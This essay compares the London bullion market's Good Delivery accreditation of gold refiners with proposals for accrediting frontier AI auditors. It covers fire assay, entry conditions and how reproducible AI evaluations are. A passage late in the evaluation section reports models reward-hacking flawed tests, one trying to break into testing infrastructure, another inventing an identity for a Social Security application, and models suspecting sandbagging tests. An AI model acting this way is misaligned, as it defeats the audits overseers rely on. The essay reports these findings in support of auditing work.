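# The London bullion market's Good Delivery list as a model for accrediting AI auditors

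## How the Good Delivery list works and what an AI auditor does

The Good Delivery List is a register of refiners whose large gold and silver bars the London wholesale market accepts. The London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), the market's trade association, keeps the list. To join, a refiner must submit its metal, laboratory and finances for examination, and once listed it undergoes a new technical test every three years. Traders can then rely on the refiner's name stamped on a bar and accept it without testing the metal again.

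AI policy has recently developed a similar need. A few companies build the most capable AI systems and make claims about their safety, but much of the evidence is confidential and takes an expert to understand. Independent auditors with access to that evidence could check the claims on everyone else's behalf, provided that somebody checks the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for a programme to accredit such firms and an oversight body that can revoke their credentials. The bullion market has long run a scheme of this kind, though for a property that is far easier to measure.

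### The bar and what listing is worth

A Good Delivery gold bar is an ingot with sloping sides that weighs about 400 troy ounces (12.5 kilograms). The troy ounce, the usual unit for precious metals, is about 31.1 grams. Under the LBMA's *Good Delivery List Rules* (2026), the bar must contain between 350 and 430 *fine* troy ounces, or ounces of pure gold. This figure is the bar's gross weight multiplied by its fineness, the share of pure metal in parts per thousand. In a specimen entry in the rulebook, a bar of 401.125 ounces with a fineness of 995.8 contains 399.440 fine ounces. The minimum fineness for gold is 995.0. Silver bars weigh about 1,000 ounces and must have a fineness of at least 999.0.

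The refiner stamps each bar with its own mark, a serial number, the fineness, and the month and year of manufacture, so anyone holding the bar can see who vouched for its purity and when. Looks count too. Holes and cracks can collect water, which distorts the recorded weight and can cause an explosion when someone melts the bar. The LBMA also treats a poor finish as a hint that the refining or assaying behind it may be substandard. (An assay is a laboratory measurement of fineness.)

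A listing is commercially valuable because of a settlement rule. According to the LBMA's *A Guide to the Loco London Precious Metals Market*, only Good Delivery bars can settle a "loco London" contract, which is a trade in metal held in London. Bars that fall short can still change hands, but whoever delivers them pays for any work needed to bring them up to standard. A second rule, almost as important, is that a buyer may not insist on a particular brand unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A buyer who dislikes the listed brand that arrives pays to have it swapped or remelted. Listing therefore makes the bars of dozens of competing refiners interchangeable, which is a large part of what a refiner gains from it.

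According to the LBMA, exchanges including the Shanghai Gold Exchange, Borsa Istanbul and CME Group use its lists to decide, in whole or in part, whose bars they accept. For example, the LBMA listed a Chinese refiner, Shenzhen Zhonghenglong Industrial, for gold on 17 August 2026. COMEX, the CME Group exchange where gold futures trade, added the company to its own list the same day "to reflect continuity at the LBMA", according to CME Group's *Change to Gold and Gold (Enhanced Delivery) Brands* (2026). Manara and Coakley, in *The Role of the Referees*, put the gold list's coverage at 85 to 92% of all the gold mined in a year.

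### From the Bank of England to the LBMA

The Bank of England set up the first list in 1750 to recognise refineries whose bars were good enough to enter the London market. The London Gold Market, a group of five bullion firms, later ran it as the List of Acceptable Melters and Assayers. According to the LBMA's *Market Standards*, the Bank recognised in the 1980s that the list needed an independent keeper, which led to the founding of the LBMA in 1987. The LBMA was independent of the five firms, but it was and is a trade association.

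In its early years the LBMA relied on two companies, Johnson Matthey and Engelhard-Clal, for technical checks. In 2000 Engelhard-Clal decided to close its refinery and laboratory at Chessington, and the LBMA took on more of the technical work itself. It invited established refiners to apply to join a larger panel of checkers. *Ensuring Excellence*, by Coakley and Manara, dates the invitation to 2001, but the LBMA's *Refereeing the Good Delivery System*, written while the work was finishing, puts it in early 2002. In April 2002 the LBMA also announced regular monitoring of every refiner on the list. The monitoring started well behind schedule, partly because the LBMA and a group of refiners agreed that the pass marks needed more work, but mostly because the new checkers were not ready. Qualifying them took about two years, even though gold assaying was by then a very old craft with a settled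 method, so assembling a panel of trusted checkers for AI audits may well take more than a few months.

The list is small. In its annual report, the LBMA (2025) counted 104 refiners, with 66 listed for gold, 83 for silver and 45 for both. It had added three new listings during the year, had 14 active applications and expected eight more shortly. GJEPC, an Indian trade body for gems and jewellery, reported 67 refiners listed for gold and 86 for silver by 17 August 2026 (*LBMA adds China's Shenzhen Zhonghenglong to Gold Good Delivery List*, 2026). It is unclear whether that count includes Shandong Gold Smelting, which the LBMA had suspended from both lists twelve days earlier.

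A listing certifies only that a refinery's bars met the required standard "when originally tested", as the LBMA (2026) put it when announcing a new silver refiner in April. Any assurance about later bars depends on the people who keep checking them.

### Who does what

The refiner casts the bars and measures them. The LBMA used to list some companies that only assayed metal, but it has moved them to the Former List, its public record of refiners and bars no longer on the main list. It now requires every listed refiner to be able to both cast and assay. An entry covers one refinery at one location, so a company with two plants applies twice.

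Referees are listed refiners that the LBMA appoints to check other refiners. Argor-Heraeus, Metalor, MKS PAMP, Rand Refinery and Tanaka were the only Referees until Agosi and the Perth Mint joined in March 2025. Coakley and Manara write that Referees examine and assay applicants' bars, cross-check samples from refiners already on the list, and make reference samples, which are test pieces whose true value the LBMA knows but the refinery being tested does not. To qualify, Referees had to assay to a much higher standard than the LBMA asks of other refiners. They are also commercial rivals of the firms they check, so the LBMA keeps the tests anonymous. Two Referees test each applicant's bars without learning whose they are, and the applicant has no direct contact with either.

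A Referee can measure a sample very precisely without knowing whether it came from ordinary production or from a batch made specially for the test. Supervisors, which are inspection companies such as ALS Inspection and Bureau Veritas Commodities, check where the sample came from. A Supervisor's representative is present in the refinery while staff take samples from a normal melt just before casting, then seals the samples and reports to the LBMA on the raw materials and the process. The refiner appoints and pays the Supervisor, but must choose one from the LBMA's list and normally pays a fixed fee.

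London vaults inspect each bar again even when its refiner is on the list, and each vault's manager has complete discretion over which bars to accept. A vault in doubt can ask the LBMA to appoint independent inspectors, but the manager may still refuse the bar whatever they conclude. To keep decisions consistent, the Bank of England and the LBMA members with London vaults meet regularly, and the LBMA's *Rules and Governance* requires vault managers to document every rejection.

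The Physical Committee sits above all of these. It is a group of experts from the physical bullion business that meets about once a month and looks after the list's standards. The LBMA Executive runs the system from day to day. It tells refiners when a retest is due, passes assay results between refiner and Referee without names attached, and approves any change to a bar's shape or markings. A separate Executive Committee makes the final decisions on applications and status.

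### What frontier AI auditing is

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification means checking whether a particular statement is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation means measuring or characterising something, such as how much help a model gives with a cyberattack. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so even a skilled researcher who probes a public chatbot doesn't qualify. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

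The risks include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with AI models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because an auditor can assess the tested model correctly and still be wrong about the developer. For example, the flagship product may be well guarded while an internal tool with broader permissions is not, or engineers may relax a filter after the audit. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade audits largely by how many such errors the auditor can rule out.

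| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What can still slip past |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Trouble in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
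| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; detailed logs and computing records; any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that no designer of the checks knew about |

The levels differ in what an auditor may conclude. A typical AAL-1 finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues guess, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit a million dollars or more, and audits at higher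 levels several million a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-2 is the first level at which they expect the auditor to be accredited. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

The best-known private organisations in this field include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies whose tests before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a report by the AI developer Anthropic, on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first audits at AAL-1. They also wrote that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and frontier AI auditing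 in their full sense did not yet exist. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who bring practical knowledge but also work for likely applicants to the accreditation scheme they propose.

### Matching the two systems

In this analogy, a bar corresponds to an audit report, a refiner to an AI auditor, and the LBMA to whoever keeps the list of auditors. The fineness stamped on the bar corresponds to the auditor's conclusion, since both are statements by the maker that other people rely on. The vault manager corresponds to anyone who receives the report and has to decide whether to trust it, such as a government buyer or an insurer. The closest equivalent to the Referee is an auditor good enough to repeat another's work. Brundage and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that a second auditor with equivalent access re-perform an audit to inspect its quality.

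The comparison is imperfect because a refiner makes the thing being tested, while an auditor judges something another company built. Suppose a Referee finds a fineness of 994 in a bar stamped 995. The refiner alone is at fault, whether the mistake happened in the furnace or in the laboratory. But suppose an auditor clears an AI system that later helps somebody carry out an attack. The auditor may have been careless, but the developer may also have withheld the relevant model or altered the system a week after the audit. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so a competent and honest auditor can issue a wrong report. The keeper of an auditors' list would have to work out who was at fault before removing anyone, a problem the LBMA rarely has with fineness.

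Success is also harder to define for an auditor, because a report that finds a developer's safeguards wanting may be an excellent report, whereas a bar below 995.0 is a bad bar. The list keeper needs to know whether the auditor's finding is correct. The LBMA checks something similar when it compares a refiner's assay of a sample with the Referees' assay of the same metal. When it assays metal, a refiner is quite like an auditor, and the assay-only companies that the LBMA once listed were even more like one. The tests of assaying are therefore a better guide for accrediting AI auditors than the tests of bars.

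AI auditors are less interchangeable than gold refiners. A London buyer normally accepts any listed brand because 400 ounces of gold from one refiner are as useful as 400 ounces from another. A reader who needs an AAL-1 report by specialists in biological weapons cannot use an AAL-2 report by information security experts instead, because the two cover different subjects. Brundage and colleagues allow for this by proposing tiers of accreditation and endorsements for particular specialities, whereas the LBMA has only one list for gold and one for silver.

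AI auditing also has no equivalent of the London settlement rule. Refiners accept the LBMA's tests because an unlisted bar cannot settle a London trade, but at the end of 2025 outside assessment was voluntary for AI developers and only a few submitted to it. Without some similar rule, a list of AI auditors would be little more than a directory. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits by suitably accredited firms before buying AI for uses such as health and defence.

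The LBMA also approves firms that audit listed refiners every year to check that they obtain their metal without financing conflict, abusing human rights or laundering money. Like AI auditors, these firms judge another company's conduct and do not make the product themselves.

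## Defining what is tested: gold purity and AI safety compared

Fineness, the purity of the gold, suits a pass mark because it is a single physical quantity that stays the same for decades, since gold doesn't corrode in a vault. If a buyer doubts the figure, any competent laboratory can cut a new sample and measure it again. AI safety tests fall short on all of these points, though how far depends on what the auditor is asking. Checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised is fairly mechanical, but deciding whether its model is safe is very different from measuring the purity of gold.

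### Fire assay, step by step

Laboratories traditionally measure fineness by fire assay, or cupellation, in which they remove everything except the gold from a small sample and weigh what is left. The international standard for the method is ISO 11426, which BSI publishes in Britain as *Jewellery and precious metals* (2021). The LBMA's Referees normally use a version called corrected fire assay, though for gold of 999.5 and above they may also use spectrographic analysis, which measures the impurities instead.

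*A Closer Look at Gold Bullion Fire Assay*, by Hinds, Sewell and Daoust, describes the procedure for a sample of 500 milligrams. The assayer adds 50 milligrams of copper, plus silver weighing two and a half times as much as the gold. The assayer then wraps the metal in lead foil and puts it in a cupel, a small porous cup, in a furnace at 1,060°C. The lead, copper and other base metals melt and oxidise, and the cupel soaks up the oxides. A bead of gold and silver remains, with traces of other metals.

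The assayer cleans the bead, flattens it, softens it with heat and rolls it into a thin strip. Nitric acid then dissolves the silver, a step called parting, and leaves a fragile, porous piece of gold known as a cornet. The assayer heats the cornet so that it won't fall apart, then weighs it. If the original 500 milligrams had a fineness of 995.0, the cornet should weigh 497.5 milligrams. A cornet of 497.4 milligrams would mean a fineness of 994.8, and the bar would fail.

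Assayers add silver to the sample because acid can penetrate an alloy that is mostly silver but cannot reach a little silver locked inside a lot of gold. The copper stops the bead from cracking in the roller.

The correction deals with small errors in the process. Some gold can soak into the cupel, and some silver can survive the acid. In every run, the laboratory therefore checks the method by testing a "proof" alongside the sample. ASTM's *E1335-04*, an American standard for bullion assays, defines a proof as a synthetic standard of similar composition. Suppose a proof that contains 497.5 milligrams of gold produces a cornet of 497.6. The process has left 0.1 milligrams too much, so the laboratory subtracts that amount from the result for the bar.

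In fire assay, parting does not remove platinum and related metals, so the assayer may weigh them as gold. Hinds and colleagues describe measuring platinum and palladium separately with X-rays. A bad sample is a more serious problem. The LBMA warns that later analysis cannot correct a sampling error, and its rules call for refiners to be confident that the molten metal is uniform before they take a test piece.

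Even the pass mark of 995.0 needs a rounding rule. Bars normally carry a fineness to four figures, and ordinary rounding would turn 994.96 into 995.0. The LBMA forbids this, so a result from 994.96 to 994.99 is recorded as 994.9 and the bar fails. Under this rule, two laboratories that get the same measurement reach the same verdict.

### Where judgement enters the gold market

Vault managers can reject a sufficiently pure bar because of its appearance. The LBMA's rules call for surfaces that are "reasonably smooth", which need not mean a mirror-like finish. Too much polishing is a fault, since very smooth bars do not stack safely. The rules forbid hammering on new gold bars, though flattening a sharp protrusion with a ball pein hammer "may be considered acceptable" in some cases. No instrument can apply standards like these, so the LBMA gives the managers guidance on telling minor imperfections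 from serious defects.

Assessing impurities also takes judgement. A 400-ounce bar at the minimum fineness contains two ounces of something other than gold, and the fineness doesn't show what it is. The LBMA sets no maximum for any individual impurity. When a refiner applies for listing, the Referees analyse its metal for individual impurities and judge whether any is present in harmful amounts.

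The Shanghai Gold Exchange does set such a maximum for silver, and this caused trouble for the Perth Mint, the Australian refiner that the LBMA later made a Referee. The trouble concerned one-kilogram bars of 99.99% gold rather than the large London bars. According to The Perth Mint (2023), refining usually leaves slightly more gold in these bars than the 99.99% the customer pays for. Refiners call the surplus "give-away" and reduce it by making sure the bar contains enough other metal. The mint describes this practice, known as doping or alloying, as normal in the industry.

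A 99.99% gold bar can contain up to 100 parts per million of other elements in total. Shanghai's specification allows no more than 50 parts per million of silver. In September 2021 the mint learned that some of its bars did not meet this specification, although it maintains that all of them were at least 99.99% gold.

The scandal broke in March 2023, when the Australian broadcaster ABC alleged that the mint might have to recall $9 billion worth of bars. The New Daily's *Gold ‘doping’ revelations damage reputation of Perth Mint* (2023) reported that the exchange had complained about two bars, and that the mint had admitted diluting gold with silver to save money at least once between 2018 and 2021. *Shanghai Gold Exchange denies report on 'doped' gold bars from Australia* (Lv and Patton, 2023) reported that the exchange then denied that the mint had sold it doped bars. That denial is hard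 to reconcile with the mint's statement of the same day, which acknowledged the doping and the missed specification. But none of these accounts includes evidence that any bar was less than 99.99% gold.

Reducing a one-kilogram bar from 99.996% gold to 99.990% saves only 0.06 grams of gold, which would come to about $540,000 on $9 billion worth of bars. In December 2021 the mint changed its process to aim for an average purity of at least 99.996%. A bar that pure contains at most 40 parts per million of other metals, so it meets Shanghai's limit on silver even if they are all silver.

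The mint could measure gold accurately enough to work very close to the purity threshold, and the problem was in a property that the purity figure did not cover. AI developers will have similar reasons to work towards whatever score an auditor or regulator asks for. A list keeper should expect this and want auditors who also check what the score does not cover.

### How far AI results depend on the test

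Much of an AI auditor's evidence comes from evaluations, tests that set a model tasks and score what it does. Current models often work as agents, using tools and taking many steps, so testers have to run them in software that supplies the tools, tracks earlier steps and handles errors. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this software a "harness" and treats it as part of the result. A model may finish a long task in a harness that retries failed actions but never finish it in a simpler one.

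An AI test's result also depends on the token budget. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, and a larger budget lets an agent work for longer. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance at simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the institute had not found the model's limit. By contrast, the measured purity of a gold sample does not rise when the laboratory spends more on the assay.

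A larger token allowance doesn't always help, though. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that several governments' AI institutes ran together in 2025. One of the models tested ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on a hard cybersecurity benchmark, yet doubling the allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million barely raised its success rate. Rewording the instructions and removing individual tools had no significant effect either. Perhaps the models were too weak to benefit from the extra help. In any case, auditors can't know in advance how sensitive a result is to the setup, so they need to vary the setup to find out.

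OpenAI recommends choosing the setup to fit the claim. To find the limit of what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest credible harness and budget, but a comparison of two models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. OpenAI has an interest in this advice, since it is addressing people who test its own products and asks them to include its coding agent, Codex, as a baseline. But the advice also makes a reassuring result harder to claim, because it asks evaluators to report a score that is still improving with effort as a lower bound on what the model can do.

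The best evidence on whether different laboratories get the same result comes from a pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government testing bodies. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on two public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems with definite answers. SQuAD2.0 is a reading test that includes questions with no answer. Its F1 score, out of 100, is lowered by both wrong and missing answers.

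| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.5 points below the American one, even though both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the teams found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was almost the same as the American one.

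Encouragingly, the institutes found the cause, but their three scores were still 1.6 percentage points apart after the correction, on a benchmark they considered too easy for current models. For most of the Good Delivery range, the LBMA expects an applicant's gold assays to be within 0.015 percentage points of the reference value. The SQuAD2.0 scores differed by more than nine points without anyone making a mistake, because the institutes had deliberately written different instructions.

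A single laboratory may not get the same answer twice either. In the 2025 exercise, two models each attempted every task in an easier cybersecurity benchmark ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the tasks, and the other did so for 57%. Averaging over several attempts reduces the uncertainty, but Seah and colleagues found little further reduction after about five.

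Scoring is harder when there is no answer key. Another part of the same exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Human annotators and two AI models judged the agents' conduct. The AI judges disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one case an AI judge identified that an agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. Unlike two assayers reading the same balance, the human annotators did not always agree among themselves. They differed, for example, on whether it was acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some marked doubtful cases as impossible to assess, while others forced them into a pass or a fail.

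Evidence of this kind is also scarce. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) identified three published joint exercises by the network, the latest from July 2025. That leaves very little evidence of how closely two good auditors would agree about one of today's leading models.

### Whether the number means what it seems to

Two laboratories can get the same result and still both be measuring the wrong thing. There is little risk of this with gold, because buyers pay for exactly what the assay measures. An AI benchmark score usually stands for something broader than the test itself, such as skill at cyberattacks, and how well it does so is called "construct validity". The network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), addresses this in its guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators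 to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to state what the definition leaves out. It also warns that automatic grading draws testers towards whatever a machine can easily score.

The network's own work with agents illustrates the difficulty. Its headline figure, a safety pass rate, averaged about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. An agent failed if it helped with fraud, but on some harmless tasks it also failed if it refused to help or couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore mixed dangerous behaviour with incompetence. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that a single overall rate is hard to interpret and suggest reporting each type of task separately.

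The NAAIMES guidance mostly covers automated tests of a model's abilities. It does not cover tests of how the model tends to behave, attempts to break its safeguards, or studies of whether it makes people better at causing harm. A safety auditor needs all three, and they are harder to standardise than a set of exam questions.

Even a well-chosen test may be unreliable if the model recognises it as a test. Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release or cause the developer to remove some of its abilities. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with 0% in the comparison samples. The correct answers are reassuring, but less so than if the model had suspected nothing.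 An auditor who could see only the answers would not have known about the suspicion.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the 2025 exercise, an agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while describing the task as a simulation. It might have refused if it had believed the task was real, but an auditor cannot tell from the transcript alone whether it would have.

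Models also find ways to score well without doing the task. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, by how long the task would take a person. METR first calculated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting them. Both calculations used the same model outputs, so the estimate depended on what METR accepted as a success.

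Figures for cheating have the same weakness. The UK AI Security Institute searched transcripts of its cybersecurity tests with an automatic monitor, and reports the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. All five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In one case, the institute had accidentally set an impossible task, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing infrastructure. The model might have behaved well on a task it could solve. NIST, the US standards institute, describes its cheating figures as what its current tool detected, and warns against treating them as absolute facts about any model.

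A sample from any part of a uniform melt of gold gives the same result, but an AI test's result can depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. In cybersecurity, the choice of tasks affected success rates more than any other factor that Seah and colleagues examined. One model succeeded over 50% of the time on one benchmark with 125,000 tokens, but barely 5% of the time on another with 150,000. An auditor could accurately report either number as the model's success rate at hacking tasks.

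AI results also go out of date, whereas a gold bar's fineness stamp does not expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems and their uses change. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those change.

### Which audit questions resemble an assay

Some audit questions avoid most of these problems. The most straightforward is whether a developer followed a stated procedure. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. Two auditors with the same access can compare the test records with the release date and should reach the same answer. The main difficulty is getting the records and checking that they are genuine and complete. But the answer doesn't show whether the procedure was any good. A developer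 could write an undemanding procedure and follow it exactly, much as a refiner can meet the 99.99% standard and still send Shanghai a bar with too much silver.

It is somewhat harder to determine whether a reported test result is reproducible. The 2024 pilot suggests that this is realistic for tests with definite answers if the auditor has the code, the exact model version and the outputs. OpenAI would also have evaluators report the harness, tools, budget and number of attempts, which another laboratory would need. A list keeper could set a tolerance for this kind of work, but it would have to be much wider than the one for gold and would vary by test. Where the score depends on someone's judgement of an agent's behaviour, the list keeper would first need to know how closely experienced graders agree.

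Showing that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than showing that it has one. One success proves that the model can do something, but a hundred failures may only mean that the tester used the wrong tools or gave up too soon. Spectrographic analysis of gold has a similar limitation. The laboratory measures each impurity and subtracts the total from 1,000, so any impurity it overlooks counts as gold. The LBMA therefore makes the refiner responsible for identifying every impurity, and lists the elements that its Referees will look for. An audit can likewise treat a dangerous ability as absent because nobody tested for it. But while the number of chemical elements is limited, nobody has a complete list of the harmful things an AI model might be able to do. A gold laboratory can also check its result by fire assay, which weighs the gold directly, but auditors have no equivalent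 way to measure safety directly. An auditor can honestly report only that it found no sign of a particular ability, using particular tools and a particular budget.

Judging whether a model is safe is the part of an AI audit least like an assay. The answer depends on who will use the model, what safeguards surround it and how much risk is tolerable, and people who accept the same test results can disagree about all three. A Referee makes a similar judgement, on a far smaller matter, when giving an opinion on whether an impurity is harmful. Responsible sourcing is a closer match, since an assay cannot settle that either. An accrediting body has no correct answer against which to mark such verdicts, so it has to examine how hard the auditor looked for problems and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. If it tested candidates only on work it could mark precisely, it might accredit firms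 that reproduce benchmark scores very well but judge risk poorly.

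## Setting entry conditions: track record, size, finances and ownership

Before the LBMA tests a refiner's metal, it checks whether the company is established, large and solvent enough to apply. Such conditions could matter even more for AI auditors, because a list keeper that cannot check whether their safety verdicts are correct must rely partly on what it knows about the firm. But the LBMA's thresholds would exclude some of the best-known AI evaluators. A list keeper would have to work out what each condition protects, and whether it could protect the same thing another way in a young field.

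### Track record and volume

The LBMA considers a refiner only if it has existed for at least five years and has refined the metal in question for at least three. The refiner must also have produced at least 10 tonnes of gold, or 50 tonnes of silver, in each of the previous three years. A growing firm can instead qualify with 3 to 5 tonnes of gold in the first year and 5 to 10 in the second, as long as it reaches 10 in the third. For silver, the amounts are 10 to 25 tonnes in the first year, 25 to 50 in the second and at least 50 in the third. Both large bars and smaller products count towards these totals.

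The LBMA believes that a refiner's ability to survive and keep meeting the standard depends partly on how much metal it handles. It gives no separate reason for the age rule, though a few years of accounts and customers presumably make an applicant easier to investigate. The volume requirement is modest for the industry. The LBMA's *Annual Report 2025* puts total refined gold production at 4,355 tonnes in 2023, or about 66 tonnes for each of the 66 refiners then on the gold list, which is more than six times the minimum.

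A five-year rule would shut out Apollo Research, founded in 2023, and Transluce, which launched in 2024. The three-year rule could exclude even more firms. Brundage and colleagues thought that frontier AI auditing in its full sense did not yet exist in December 2025, so no firm could show three years of it before the end of 2028. An age rule offers some protection against a firm that forms to win one contract and closes before anyone challenges its report. Requiring two years in existence and a record of finished work would give much the same protection and exclude fewer good applicants.

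Completed audits are the nearest equivalent to tonnes of gold, but simply counting them would reward shallow work, since a firm could finish several AAL-1 audits in the time one AAL-2 audit takes. A list keeper might ask for three substantial evaluations in three years and check how many days of work each took. It should count academic evaluations and tests done for governments, much as the LBMA counts metal of any shape. Even then, a new firm of very experienced people would have to wait to qualify.

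The LBMA relaxes the volume rule for refiners already listed for one metal that produce the other as a by-product. A refiner that makes more than 1,000 tonnes of silver a year can add gold if it produces only 2 tonnes of it, while one that makes 100 to 250 tonnes of silver needs 8. A newly listed refiner can't use the relaxed rule until it has passed its three-yearly retest. An AI auditor accredited for cybersecurity could likewise add biological risks with a shorter record than a newcomer. The list keeper would already know the firm's finances and management, but would still have to check that it had hired biologists.

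### Money and insurance

A refiner needs a tangible net worth of at least £15 million, which normally means what it owns minus what it owes, leaving out assets such as goodwill that have no physical form. The LBMA wants refiners to have money mainly so that they can respond to legitimate complaints about their bars. For refiners on the Good Delivery list, it accepts a parent company's letter of guarantee in place of the volume and net worth minimums.

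An AI auditor would respond to a justified complaint by doing the work again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors whose conclusions lack support should pay for new analysis or tests. At the prices Brundage and colleagues guess, a net worth of £15 million would pay for dozens of AAL-1 audits, far more than an auditor would need to redo faulty work.

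AI auditors also need savings so that they can survive losing a client, which makes them freer to publish bad news about it. This need hardly arises with gold. A list keeper could therefore ask auditors to hold enough to cover six months' running costs plus the cost of repeating their largest audit. A young nonprofit would find this difficult if its donors pay for projects but not reserves. A university or foundation could guarantee its finances, as a parent company does for a refiner, provided the guarantor has no financial stake in an AI developer.

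The LBMA also requires a "sufficient level of insurance for precious metals", without naming a figure. A refiner's obvious risk is theft, but an AI auditor is more likely to leak a developer's secrets or be sued over a wrong report, so it would need cyber and professional liability cover. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, so insurance might be hard to buy, and a strict requirement would then let insurers decide who can audit AI.

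Insurance also does little good if somebody steals a frontier model from an auditor's computers, since a payout can't recover every copy. Kalkar and colleagues want the overseeing body to check the physical security and cybersecurity of both the firm and its staff. These checks are a better safeguard, and a small auditor can pass them by working on the developer's premises and storing very little itself.

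### Owners, references and a first audit

An applicant must give the LBMA a chart of its corporate structure, the names of its directors, and the addresses and holdings of at least five principal shareholders, if it has that many. The LBMA and other market participants need this information to know whom they are dealing with before they open an account for a refiner or trade with it. The applicant must also have written policies on risks such as money laundering, bribery and sanctions.

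The main concern with an AI auditor is that a developer might own it, fund it or later employ its staff. Shareholder lists reveal little of this, and nonprofits have no shareholders, so a list keeper would do better to ask for the auditor's five largest sources of income, including gifts in kind. METR, for example, is funded by donations but has also received access and tokens from the companies whose models it assesses. Staff shareholdings matter too, and Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule by Stosz and others (2025) that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares directly. Former employees of AI developers, who are among the most knowledgeable candidates, would have to sell their shares in a company or stay off its audits.

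The LBMA asks each applicant for a letter about its financial standing from its country's central bank. If the central bank won't write one, a regulated exchange can, provided it offers at least two of three services (trading, clearing, and vaulting and delivery of precious metals). With the LBMA's agreement, a government ministry or well-known commercial bank can also write the letter. The institution that writes it risks its own reputation and may know things that the accounts don't show.

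A government AI institute that has worked with an auditor could write a similar letter. But many countries have no such institute, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes evaluators from the Global South as already underrepresented. A government could also withhold its letter from an auditor that had criticised a favoured national company. A list keeper should therefore accept letters from universities and national standards bodies instead. It should not accept one from an AI developer, which could reward a lenient auditor with a good reference.

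Refiners must also pass a responsible sourcing audit before listing. The closest equivalent for AI auditors would be an outside review of their funding, conflict-of-interest rules and handling of confidential information, because an auditor's reports can look sound even when a client has quietly influenced them. This review would cost a small firm proportionally more than a large one, unless the reviewer adjusted the work to the firm's size.

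The LBMA can reject an applicant that meets every condition, and it doesn't have to give reasons. This lets it act on a well-founded suspicion about an owner that it could not prove in public. The same power would be much harder to defend in AI auditing once the law requires developers to use accredited firms. A rejected auditor would lose access to that work, and outsiders could not tell whether it was incompetent or had offended someone influential. Kalkar and colleagues point to ABET, an American nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees, as a body with published criteria and formal appeals. A rejected AI auditor should at least get written reasons and an appeal, even if some of the evidence about its owners stays confidential.

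### A worked example

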